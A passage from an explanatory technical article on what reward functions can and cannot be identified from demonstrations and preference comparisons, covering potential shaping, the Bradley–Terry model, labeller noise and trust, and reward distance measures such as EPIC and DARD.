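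The theorem also assumes that the reward can depend on the next state. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, S′-redistribution disappears. Skalse and colleagues caution that this restriction may or may not be warranted. In the commuter's case it would be wrong, because the observer would conclude that a bus ride is worth 9 whether or not the bus is late. Potential shaping remains even under this restriction, as the swapped controls show, because the log-policy reward depends only on the state and action.

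### Evidence that narrows the set

A second expert with the same reward can help if that expert weighs the future differently. Suppose the second expert has the same β as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. At B, this expert would still step left 10 percent of the time under the log-policy reward, but 7 percent under the goal-like reward and 40 percent under the retreat-like reward. Watching the second expert would therefore show which of the three rewards are wrong. In the corridor, only one reward is consistent with both experts' policies.

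Cao and colleagues give the general condition, for rewards that depend on the state and action. The two experts share a reward but may differ in their discount factors, γ and γ̃, or in their transition probabilities. Consider functions w and w̃ for which

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, where Ẽ is the average under the second expert's transition probabilities. If this can hold only when at least one of the functions is constant, the two policies fix the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong one. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement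 Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and treats separately the case where only the discount factor differs.

The condition fails if actions do not affect which state comes next, because the future then plays no part in the expert's choices and changing the discount factor does not change them. Even when the condition holds, two experts with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89 behave almost identically, so small errors in estimating their policies could cause large errors in the inferred reward.

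Demonstrations under two discount factors also leave S′-redistribution unresolved, because they identify only the average reward of each action. To separate the reward for an on-time ride from the reward for a late one, the observer needs to see the bus run with different punctuality. If the average reward were known to be 9 when 80 percent of rides are on time and 6 when 20 percent are, solving the two equations would give 10 for an on-time ride and 5 for a late one. But the average reward of an action then differs between the environments, and the theorem of Cao and colleagues applies only when it is the same.

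Sometimes observing a single expert with a deadline is enough to identify the reward. Distant rewards matter less as time runs out, so the change in the expert's behaviour provides the same kind of information as a second discount factor. Cao and colleagues show that this works in a deterministic environment if the reward does not change over time, the observer knows the reward for the final state, and the expert starts in a state it can stay in. If every state can be reached within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps is long enough.

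Restricting the form of the reward can also narrow the set of possible rewards. One popular restriction is that the reward depends only on the current state. This assumption is associated with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2018. Cao and colleagues found the original conditions for identifying such a reward imprecise and supplied their own. Two states are linked if the agent could move to either one from the same state. In a deterministic environment, the expert's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states.

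This can fail for a worker who alternates between days at the office and nights at home. Every office state leads to a home state and every home state to an office state, so no link joins the two groups. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every office state and subtracting 10 from that of every home state changes nothing, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. One version of the reward can therefore describe someone who loves work and dreads home, and another the reverse.

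The corridor passes the test, so exactly one state-only reward explains an expert who steps right 90 percent of the time: −2.79 at A, −0.35 at B and −2.55 at C. If the expert's true reward were the goal-like one in the table, which depends on the step taken, an algorithm restricted to state-only rewards would still return these three numbers. A reader might then conclude that the expert finds B pleasant. The answer is unique because the algorithm assumes that the reward depends only on the state, and no one can tell from the demonstrations that this assumption is false.

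Another common restriction is to treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the kerb. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the weights are identifiable when every change to them would alter the distribution of the expert's journeys. The squared error in the weights, measured so that weights with more influence on behaviour count for more, then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

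### Choosing from what remains

Some methods use a convention to return a single reward, without learning anything more about the expert. An algorithm might choose the candidate with the most zeros, fix the average reward at zero or set ν to zero. Such a method would return the same candidate even if another reward from the same equivalence class were the true one. Watching an expert with a different discount factor does provide new information, because the second policy would have been different under that other reward.

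A preference for zeros does not guarantee a single answer. In the corridor, rewards that fit the 90 percent policy have at most three zeros, and several have exactly three. One gives 0 for every step right and a penalty of about 2.3 for every step left. Another gives 0 for every step left, 2.2 for each of the first two steps right and 22.9 for entering G. The first appears to penalize turning back, while the second appears to reward reaching the end. If the observer has independent reasons to think the true reward is sparse, the preference for zeros is a substantive assumption about that reward and could be wrong. Without such reasons, the preference only makes the answer simpler.

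Algorithms can also contain unstated conventions. Cao and colleagues point out that a widely used family of maximum-entropy methods implicitly treats the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming that the expert does not look ahead. That assumption is usually false, but it is harmless for reproducing the expert's behaviour, since any value function fits.

Another option is to keep every candidate reward and choose an action that does acceptably under all of them. Suppose the observer knows that cycling is worth 6 and that a bus ride used to average 9, and believes that both bus rewards lie between 0 and 20. If punctuality falls to 20 percent, taking the bus from home could be worth anything from 2.0 to 15.5. Someone who wants the best guaranteed result would cycle. Someone who wants to minimise the largest possible regret (the loss compared with the best choice) would take the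 bus, because its regret is at most 4.0, against 9.5 for cycling. Under the true reward, cycling is slightly better. Keeping the whole set shows the uncertainty, but the decision still depends on the range of rewards allowed and on the attitude to risk.

### An expert who plans in an unknown way

All these results assume that the observer knows how the expert turns rewards into actions. People are forgetful, impatient and systematically biased, so an observer might want to infer the reward and the planning method together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone can never determine which combination of reward and planning method produced it.

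They define a planner as a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. A planner and a reward fit the expert's policy π if p(R) = π. For any reward at all, some planner fits, for example one that ignores the reward and always returns π. Three kinds of explanation are especially hard to exclude:

- The expert has no preferences and simply follows π.
- The expert cares only about performing the actions in π and plans just one step ahead.
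- The expert has the opposite of the true reward and is exactly as bad at pursuing it as the real expert is good at pursuing the true one.

The third explanation is that the commuter hates arriving on time but takes the bus because they consistently plan terribly. If p is the true planner, let −p be the planner with −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is the observed policy. This holds in every environment, so watching the commuter in other towns would not rule this explanation out.

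When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Any planner and reward that fit the expert can be run to produce π. A few more lines of code can then turn π into a planner that ignores the reward, or into a reward of 1 for doing what π does. These empty explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest one that fits. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes only a few lines, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the true one.

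This argument depends on the programming language. A contrived language could express the true explanation as a single symbol and make every alternative extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the explanation people would accept is considerably more complex than the empty ones. A realistic account of someone's planning would have to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person's judgment can change with the order of the questions. If the conjecture is right, a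 preference for simplicity would favour the wrong explanation. The result about opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture.

Separating an inferred reward from the planner it was inferred with and giving it to a competent planner can have serious consequences. A reversed reward paired with a reversed planner predicts the commuter's behaviour perfectly, but a good planner given the same reward would make the commuter late every day. Caution offers little protection when every reward within fixed bounds remains possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, in that case, any policy risks at least half the largest regret any policy could incur.

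### Testing the model of the expert

Observers can test some assumptions about planning by watching the expert in more than one environment. One environment is not enough to test the entropy-maximising model, because any policy that gives every action positive probability fits some reward. In the corridor, once policies at two discount factors have fixed the reward, the observer can predict what the expert will do at a third. If the prediction is wrong, some part of the model is wrong. The expert might not maximise entropy, or the reward might have changed between observations.

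Such tests can only compare explanations that predict different behaviour. They can show that an expert is impatient, but they can't rule out the reversed planner with the reversed reward, which predicts the same behaviour. To rule it out, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions. The argument rules out inference from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not inference that starts with modest assumptions about people and uses evidence to settle the rest.

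Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely correct, so it matters which errors in those assumptions an inference can tolerate. A small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an expert with a discount factor of 0.98 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward 100 steps later. The later reward must be about 7.5, but an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would infer that it is only about 2.7.

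Researchers have tried to reduce such errors by modelling known features of human behaviour, such as risk aversion and impatience that changes over time. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them. Learning the behavioural model from data has proved harder. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model and the reward in separate steps and reported significant practical difficulties.

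## A reward inferred from comparisons of behaviour

We cannot tell whether the commuter likes being late by watching them, but we could find out by asking whether an on-time bus ride or a late one was better. Comparisons like this are another common source of data for reward learning. A labeller picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, which requires recognising good behaviour but not producing it. The learner then searches for a reward function that explains many such choices.

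### Why mistakes are informative

A fragment is any finite stretch of behaviour, from a single step upwards. Its return G(ζ) is the sum of its rewards, discounted from its first step. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a labeller prefers fragment ζ₁ to fragment ζ₂ with probability

P(ζ₁ preferred to ζ₂) = σ(β[G(ζ₁) − G(ζ₂)]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

As with the noisy expert, β measures how reliably the labeller picks the better option. Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 to estimate the playing strengths of competitors, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

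The frequency of labellers' mistakes shows how large a difference in return is, which economists call cardinal information. If labellers choose one fragment with probability p, the difference is ln(p/(1 − p))/β. A labeller who never made mistakes would always choose the better fragment, whether it was slightly or far better, so the choices would reveal only the order of the returns, which is ordinal information.

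The table compares the original reward in the commuter's town with one that gives 7 for an on-time ride and 1 for a late one, with β = 1.

| | Original reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Return of an on-time bus morning | 9 | 6.3 |
| Return of cycling | 6 | 6 |
| Return of a late bus morning | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Labellers prefer the on-time bus to cycling | 95% | 57% |
| Labellers prefer cycling to the late bus | 82% | 99% |
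| Average return of taking the bus | 8.1 | 5.2 |

Both rewards rank the three mornings in the same order, and likewise every shorter fragment, such as a bus ride without the walk, so a perfect labeller would give identical answers under both. But the bus is the better choice under the first reward, and cycling is under the second. Noisy labellers would reveal the difference, because they would choose the on-time bus over cycling much less often under the second reward.

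A perfect labeller can still reveal the relative sizes of reward differences by comparing gambles. Under the original reward, cycling is as good as a bus that is on time with probability 1/3. Under the changed reward, that probability rises to 0.94. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this method to derive numerical utilities from choices between lotteries.

### What each kind of comparison leaves free

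Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited comparisons of several kinds. In the table, "full course" means a whole course of behaviour from a starting state, and "constant initial shaping" means potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. The noisy labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known β.

| Comparison | Labeller | What stays free |
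|---|---|---|
| Any possible fragments | Noisy | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Full courses | Noisy | Constant initial shaping; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Any possible fragments | Perfect | Scale; rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the individual rewards and leaves zero at zero |
| Full courses | Perfect | At least constant initial shaping, scale and rewards of unreachable transitions |
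| Gambles over full courses | Perfect | Constant initial shaping; scale; rewards of unreachable transitions |

If β is unknown, the reward's scale is also undetermined in the noisy cases. The fourth row gives only a minimum because Skalse and colleagues did not find the exact answer for that case.

Suppose every episode in the four-state corridor starts at A. The shaping with potentials 4, 2 and 1 lowers the return of every full course by 4. No comparison of full courses can detect this, because the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on differences in return. If some episodes started at B, the shaping would lower their returns by only 2, and comparing courses from different starts could reveal it. Labellers would prefer walking from B to walking from A 52 percent of the time under the original reward and 89 percent under the shaped one. If labellers only compare courses with the same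 start, the shaping remains undetectable. Language-model reward models have prompt offsets for the same reason.

Comparisons of fragments reveal the shaping because a fragment can end in any state, and its shaped return includes the discounted potential of that state. From B, the agent can step back to A or forward to C. Both steps earn 0 under the original reward, so labellers with β = 1 would choose each step half the time. Under the shaped reward, the steps earn 1.6 and −1.1, and labellers would prefer the step back with probability σ(2.7), or about 94 percent. The learner can find the reward of any single step by comparing a fragment with a copy that continues for that step, because the two returns differ only by the step's discounted reward.

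Both kinds of comparison also distinguish between rewards that differ by S′-redistribution, because the labeller sees which next state occurred. Under the commuter's original reward, labellers would prefer an on-time ride to a late one 99 percent of the time. Under the redistributed reward, which gives 8 to an on-time ride and 13 to a late one, they would do so less than 1 percent of the time. A reward learned from such comparisons would therefore still be right if the buses became less punctual. But it would be unreliable for a tram line the town hasn't built yet, because nobody could have compared rides on it.

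These results assume that labellers may compare fragments of different lengths. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on length to future work, but such limits can matter a great deal. Suppose labellers compare only corridor fragments of equal length, none of which continues after the agent reaches G. Adding 0.2 to the reward of every step then raises both returns in each pair by the same amount, so it doesn't change any comparison. But staying at A forever now has a return of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, while walking to G has a return of only 1.35. An agent trained on the learned reward could therefore learn never to reach G, even if that reward fits every comparison perfectly.

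### Shaping that comes from the labellers

Demonstrations and comparisons of full trajectories don't determine the potential in a learned reward, so any potential it contains comes from the learning algorithm. If labellers instead compare fragments of varied lengths, the potential has to fit their answers and may reflect how they judge.

For example, a labeller might care only about reaching G but give credit for progress towards it. This labeller scores each fragment by its return plus the discounted value of the state where it ends, minus the value of the state where it starts. If the labeller uses the optimal values, these scores equal the returns under the corridor's ideal potential, so stepping from B to C scores 0 and stepping from B to A scores −0.171. With β = 10, the labeller prefers the step forward 85 percent of the time, whereas a labeller who counted only rewards already collected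 would choose each step half the time. An algorithm that assumes the labeller counts only rewards already collected would therefore learn a penalty for stepping back.

The penalty on backward steps reflects the labeller's judgments, but the labeller may dislike those steps in themselves or only because they lose progress. The labeller's answers are the same in both cases, so they identify the score the labeller gives but not the reason for it. The two possible rewards differ only by potential shaping, so they lead to the same best policy.

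### When the noise is unknown

Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose labellers prefer one option 75 percent of the time in one pair and 99.9 percent of the time in a second pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward in the second pair is 6.3 times that in the first. Under Thurstone's 1927 model, which assumes normally distributed noise, it is 4.6 times. If a labeller instead presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time for every pair, the choices reveal only which option has the higher reward.

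Large differences are also hard to measure with finite data. With β = 1, a difference of 10 produces one mistake in about 22,000 comparisons, and a difference of 12 produces one in about 163,000. Almost no data set repeats a comparison often enough to distinguish the two differences.

**Attention and defaults.** An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good. It may also mean that labellers missed an important difference, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents both possibilities by writing the log-odds of a choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), as

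ℓ = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the labeller would see after careful thought. The multiplier β now measures attention and can vary from pair to pair. The default η is the labeller's tendency to favour one option for other reasons, such as its format or the order in which the two appear.

Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate these three quantities. For any reward and any attention levels, setting η = ℓ − βΔ for each pair reproduces the choices exactly. If labellers prefer the step back to A in the corridor 94 percent of the time, the shaped reward explains this with no default, and the original reward explains it equally well with a default of 2.7 in favour of fragments where the agent moves left.

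Ruling out defaults helps only partly. Any reward that puts each compared pair in the right order still fits, because β = ℓ/Δ can be adjusted to match any size of difference. The labellers' mistakes then no longer provide information about the size of reward differences, so the learner can recover only a ranking. Neither more labels nor a larger reward model removes this ambiguity.

The repairs Xing proposes are mostly plans for future work. They include helping labellers notice important differences, recording how long they take, and reporting a range of possible rewards under explicit limits on attention. To illustrate the value of timing, Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of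 the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took an average of 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 for the largest differences. The result may not apply to judgments of written answers, where response time could also depend on length and reading speed.

Making up for labellers' inattention by paying for more labels is expensive. Xing shows that when the difference Δ between two options is small, the number of labels needed to tell which is better grows at least in proportion to 1/(βΔ)², where β measures the labeller's attention. Halving attention therefore quadruples the minimum number of labels.

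**A learned noise level.** Labellers often disagree, and some reward models try to represent this by learning two numbers for each response, a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. If the noise is normal, the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is the standard normal distribution function Φ_N evaluated at

(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²).

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the preference probabilities stay the same if a constant is added to every mean, or if all means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same positive number. If 84 percent of labellers prefer the first response, the means could differ by 2 with standard deviations of 1.4 each, or by 20 with standard deviations of 14 each. A large standard deviation in the output therefore does not by itself show that people disagree strongly.

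Their repair is to collect two extra yes-or-no labels for each response, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores of the two proportions of "yes" answers, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + sz₁.

For instance, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84 percent of people place a response above the first and 31 percent above the second. The normal scores are about 1 and −0.5, so both s and r are about 0.67. The reward can now be interpreted as placing the response about two-thirds of the way from "acceptable" to "good".

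Anchors require a second kind of label, which most preference data sets lack. Fang and colleagues generate them from the scores of another reward model or a language-model judge. This takes little effort, but the scale then depends on how that model rates behaviour, which may differ from how people would rate it.

**Trust in individual labellers.** Some labellers are careless, and a few may deliberately give wrong answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) learns a trust value α for each labeller along with the reward, and models the probability that the labeller chooses ζ₁ over ζ₂ as σ(α[G(ζ₁) − G(ζ₂)]). An α near zero means the labeller's answers are ignored, and a negative α means they are reversed.

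Changing the sign of every return and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which is the same problem as the reversed planner with the reversed reward. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if enough comparisons and labellers overlap, the data determine the returns up to an added constant and a multiplier that may be negative. Setting the largest absolute trust value to 1 fixes the scale but still leaves two opposite rewards.

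To choose between them, Hosseini and colleagues start training with a reward of zero and equal trust in every labeller, so the majority determines the first update. In simulations with three reliable labellers and one who always favoured the worse option, this method found the right sign in all 200 runs. When training started from a large random reward, it did so in 36 percent. With one reliable labeller and three adversarial ones, the method chose the reversed reward every time. It therefore needs reliable labellers to outnumber adversarial ones, and the comparisons alone are not enough to confirm that they do.

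### When no reward fits the comparisons

Sometimes no reward can explain people's choices. If people usually prefer rock to scissors, scissors to paper and paper to rock, no set of scores for the three will reproduce those preferences.

The problem can arise even when every majority prefers the better option. Xing gives an example with three items, here called X, Y and Z, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. In one version, labellers choose X over Y 60 percent of the time, X over Z 60 percent, and Y over Z 88 percent, because the flaws in Z are easy to notice beside Y. The log-odds are about 0.4, 0.4 and 2. If each item had a single score that explained these choices, the log-odds for X over Z would be the sum of the other two, about 2.4, instead of 0.4. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives X about 0.98, Y about 1.11 and Z 0, so it ranks Y above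 X even though most labellers correctly prefer X.

If any reward fits, the log-odds around a loop must sum to zero, so the sum can serve as a test. Xing applied it to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Loops that no set of scores could explain made up 4.2 percent of the squared log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce an average of 2.5 percent. The excess was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. Varying attention is only one possible cause, because the votes also combine many people and prompts.

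A biased reward can pass the test. If labellers give every concise answer the same bonus, the log-odds still sum to zero around each loop, and the bonus becomes part of the learned reward.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that when no reward fits exactly, training finds the one whose choice probabilities differ least, on average, from the labellers'. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions, and the average gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If X and Y appear together twice as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit changes to about 1.09 for X and 1.00 for Y, so X moves back to the top even though the labellers' preferences are the same. When the Bradley–Terry model is false, the ranking in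 a learned reward can therefore depend on which comparisons the developers chose to collect.

Developers can avoid this by designing the data so that the model holds. Pukdee and colleagues show that it does if, for each prompt, the preferred response comes from one distribution p₊ and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋. A developer could arrange this with one generator of good answers and one of bad answers. The learned reward is then

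r(x, y) = ln[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)],

up to an added constant for each prompt. This makes the reward precise, but what it measures is how much more often the good generator produces a response than the bad one. If the good generator produces a particular answer four times as often, the answer scores ln 4, or about 1.4, even if the only reason is a habit of style.

Another option is to drop the single score and estimate the probability of each preference separately. The survey by Fang and colleagues describes several methods that do this. They can represent loops, but for 32 items they must estimate 496 pairwise probabilities, whereas the Bradley–Terry model has only 31 free scores.

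## Comparing two rewards through a standard form

Suppose one team infers a reward from demonstrations, another learns one from comparisons, and someone wants to know whether the two rewards lead to the same behaviour. The table shows two ways to compare rewards in the four-state corridor, applied to the original reward, which is 1 for entering G, and four others. The raw distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two rewards over the six possible steps. The last column uses a better method, on a scale from 0 to 2.

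| Reward compared with the original | Raw distance | Distance between standard forms |
|---|---|---|
| The shaped reward | 3.23 | 0 |
| 10 for entering G | 9 | 0 |
| −1 for every step left | 2 | 0.31 |
| −1 for entering G | 2 | 2 |

The shaped reward is further from the original in raw distance than a reward that punishes the agent for reaching G. That punishment is exactly as far from the original as a penalty on steps left, even though the agent still walks straight to G under that penalty. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for entering G lead to opposite behaviour, but they are only 0.02 apart because the numbers are small.

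The better method puts each reward into a standard form that removes potential shaping, rescales both forms to the same size, and measures the distance between them. The first step is called canonicalization because it maps all equivalent rewards to one standard member of their class. The distance is called a pseudometric because it can be zero between two different rewards.

### The corridor in standard form

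One way to remove shaping is to choose a reference policy, compute its value function V under each reward, and replace the reward r of every step from s to s′ with

r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The reference policy here is to always walk right. Its values at A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 under the original reward and −3.19, −1.1 and 0 under the shaped one. For the step from B back to A, the original reward gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and the shaped reward gives 1.6 + 0.9 × (−3.19) + 1.1 = −0.171. The two results also match for each of the other five steps. Converting either reward therefore gives the advantages in the earlier corridor table, which are 0 for every step right and slightly negative for every step left.

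The penalty on steps left is already in standard form, because an agent that always walks right never incurs it. Dividing each form by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values, removes differences in scale. The steps B → A, C → B and A → A then have values of −0.64, −0.71 and −0.30 under the original reward and −0.58 each under the penalty. The distance between the two sets of values is 0.31. Walking right is best under both rewards, but they differ in how bad each step left is compared with the others.

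The standard form depends on the reference policy. The table shows the form shared by the original and shaped rewards under three reference policies, one of which steps left or right with equal probability.

| Step | Always right | Random | Always left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B → C | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| C → G | 0 | 0.26 | 1 |
| B → A | −0.171 | −0.14 | 0 |
| C → B | −0.19 | −0.26 | 0 |
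| A → A (stay) | −0.081 | −0.04 | 0 |

Any of the three forms would show that the original and shaped rewards are equivalent. When two rewards are not equivalent, the distance between them depends on the reference policy. For example, the distance between the original reward and the penalty on steps left is 0.31 in the first column's form, 0.21 in the second's and 0.14 in the third's. A distance of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reference policy was used.

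The choice of reference also affects how a reader would interpret the reward. In the always-right form, entering G has the same value as any other step right, so nothing shows that the reward comes from reaching G. A reader would probably conclude that the designer wanted to punish turning back. The always-left form restores the designer's original table, but only because an agent that always steps left earns nothing under the original reward. If the designer had instead written small penalties for turning back, equal to the numbers in the first column, the always-left form would still show a single reward of 1 for entering G. A form can be useful for comparing rewards without making them easier to interpret, so choosing a readable form is a separate problem.

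### EPIC: a form without a policy

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first distance of this kind in 2020 and called it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. They wanted it to apply to environments that nobody has seen yet, so their formula uses neither a policy nor transition probabilities:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are independent random states. The average of R(s, A, S′) is what an agent would earn on average by jumping from s to a random state. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers every reward for leaving s by 1, and this average by 1 too, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The average of γR(s′, A, S′) cancels the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes a constant.

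EPIC handles scale and distance together through the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms. The Pearson distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Someone has to choose the transitions over which to compute the correlation, and Gleave and colleagues call this choice the coverage distribution.

A small EPIC distance limits how much can go wrong. Suppose R_A is the true reward, but the agent follows the best policy for R_B. Its regret, the return it loses compared with the best policy for R_A, is at most

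16K‖R_A‖₂D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. The constant K describes coverage: at any given time, neither of the two best policies may make a transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. The bound holds for any transition probabilities that meet this condition, so it can apply to environments where nobody has tested the reward.

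The bound is loose, however. K is never below 1, so with γ = 0.9 the multiplier on the distance is at least 160 times the size of the rewards. In the corridor, if the coverage is spread evenly over all 32 combinations of state, action and next state, K can be as high as 32, which raises the multiplier to 5,120 times the size of the rewards. An EPIC distance of 0.01 would then guarantee nothing, because the bound would exceed 0.81, the most an agent can lose there. The theorem mainly shows that the regret approaches zero as the distance does.

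A large EPIC distance does not guarantee a large regret, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could guarantee this in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies get the same return, so the regret is zero for any pair of rewards.

### How well EPIC predicts training

Their main experiment used a simulated maze in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards from data generated from the true reward, using four methods: regression on reward labels, learning from comparisons, and two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). In one AIRL version the reward depended only on the state, and in the other it also depended on the action. They then measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true one and trained new policies on it, both in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall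 in a different place.

The table gives the distances for two coverage distributions, one from an agent that moves at random and one from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. The last two columns give the trained policies' true return, averaged over nine training runs. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance (random) | Distance (mixture) | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
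|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, the distance separates the two that work from the two that fail, even in the test maze. It does not predict small differences in performance. Policies trained on the comparison reward did slightly better in the test maze than policies trained on the true reward, so gaps of that size probably come from the training process.

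The AIRL rows also show why a good policy is weak evidence for a good reward. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward. The policies trained this way did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards did badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the first policies made but not on those a new policy tries while learning.

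The Mirage reward is designed to make the distance misleading. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent that moves at random rarely gets there, so under random coverage Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. The mixture reaches the spot often enough for the distance to reflect the difference. No method that checks a reward only at certain inputs can reveal what the reward does elsewhere, and this also applies to training a policy and watching it.

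Correlating the returns of whole episodes is a simpler way to compare rewards, but shaping changes those returns by different amounts when episodes start in different places. In a test where the agent moves along a line towards the origin, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, whereas EPIC's estimate was below 0.001.

Outside benchmarks, the true reward is usually unknown. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances among rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and argue that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. This inference is reasonable when the methods fail independently, but rewards learned from the same flawed data could also form a cluster.

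### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's formula requires a reward for a transition from any state to any other, even if that transition is impossible. A hand-written reward function can supply these rewards, but a learned one is trained only on transitions that occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contain nothing like this, so the network's output for it is likely to be arbitrary.

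In the corridor, one such output can change which real step has the highest value in EPIC's standard form. Suppose the original reward gives 1 for entering G from any other state, including by impossible jumps, and 0 for everything else. With all four states equally likely in the averages, the standard form is 0.58 for C → G and −0.19 for the other five real steps. Suppose a learned reward matches the original everywhere except that it is 4 too high for a jump from A straight to G. No agent can make that jump, so the error does not change behaviour, but it does enter the averages. In the new standard form, B → A has the highest value of the real steps, at 0.48, ahead of C → G at 0.36. With the six real steps weighted equally, the EPIC distance between the two rewards rises from 0 to 0.51.

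Wulfe and colleagues reduce this problem with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It uses a model of the environment, which may itself be learned, to choose the next states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The first two averages therefore include only possible transitions. The last one can still include impossible transitions, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′. In the corridor, the agent can get from B to A and from C to G, so the transformed reward for B → C can include the jump from A to G. That jump affects only one of the six real steps under DARD, compared with all six under EPIC.

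Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and argue that these leftover transitions are at least close to possible ones. In two simulated physical settings, multi-agent navigation and a robotic arm, they found that, for learned rewards, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC did. However, DARD compares rewards under only one set of dynamics. Two rewards that agree on every possible transition may still lead to different behaviour once the environment changes, and EPIC can sometimes detect this because it also compares rewards on impossible transitions.

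### STARC: matching the order of all policies

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes S′-redistribution. They therefore give the commuter's original and altered bus rewards different standard forms, even though each policy has the same return under both rewards as long as the buses are as punctual as usual.

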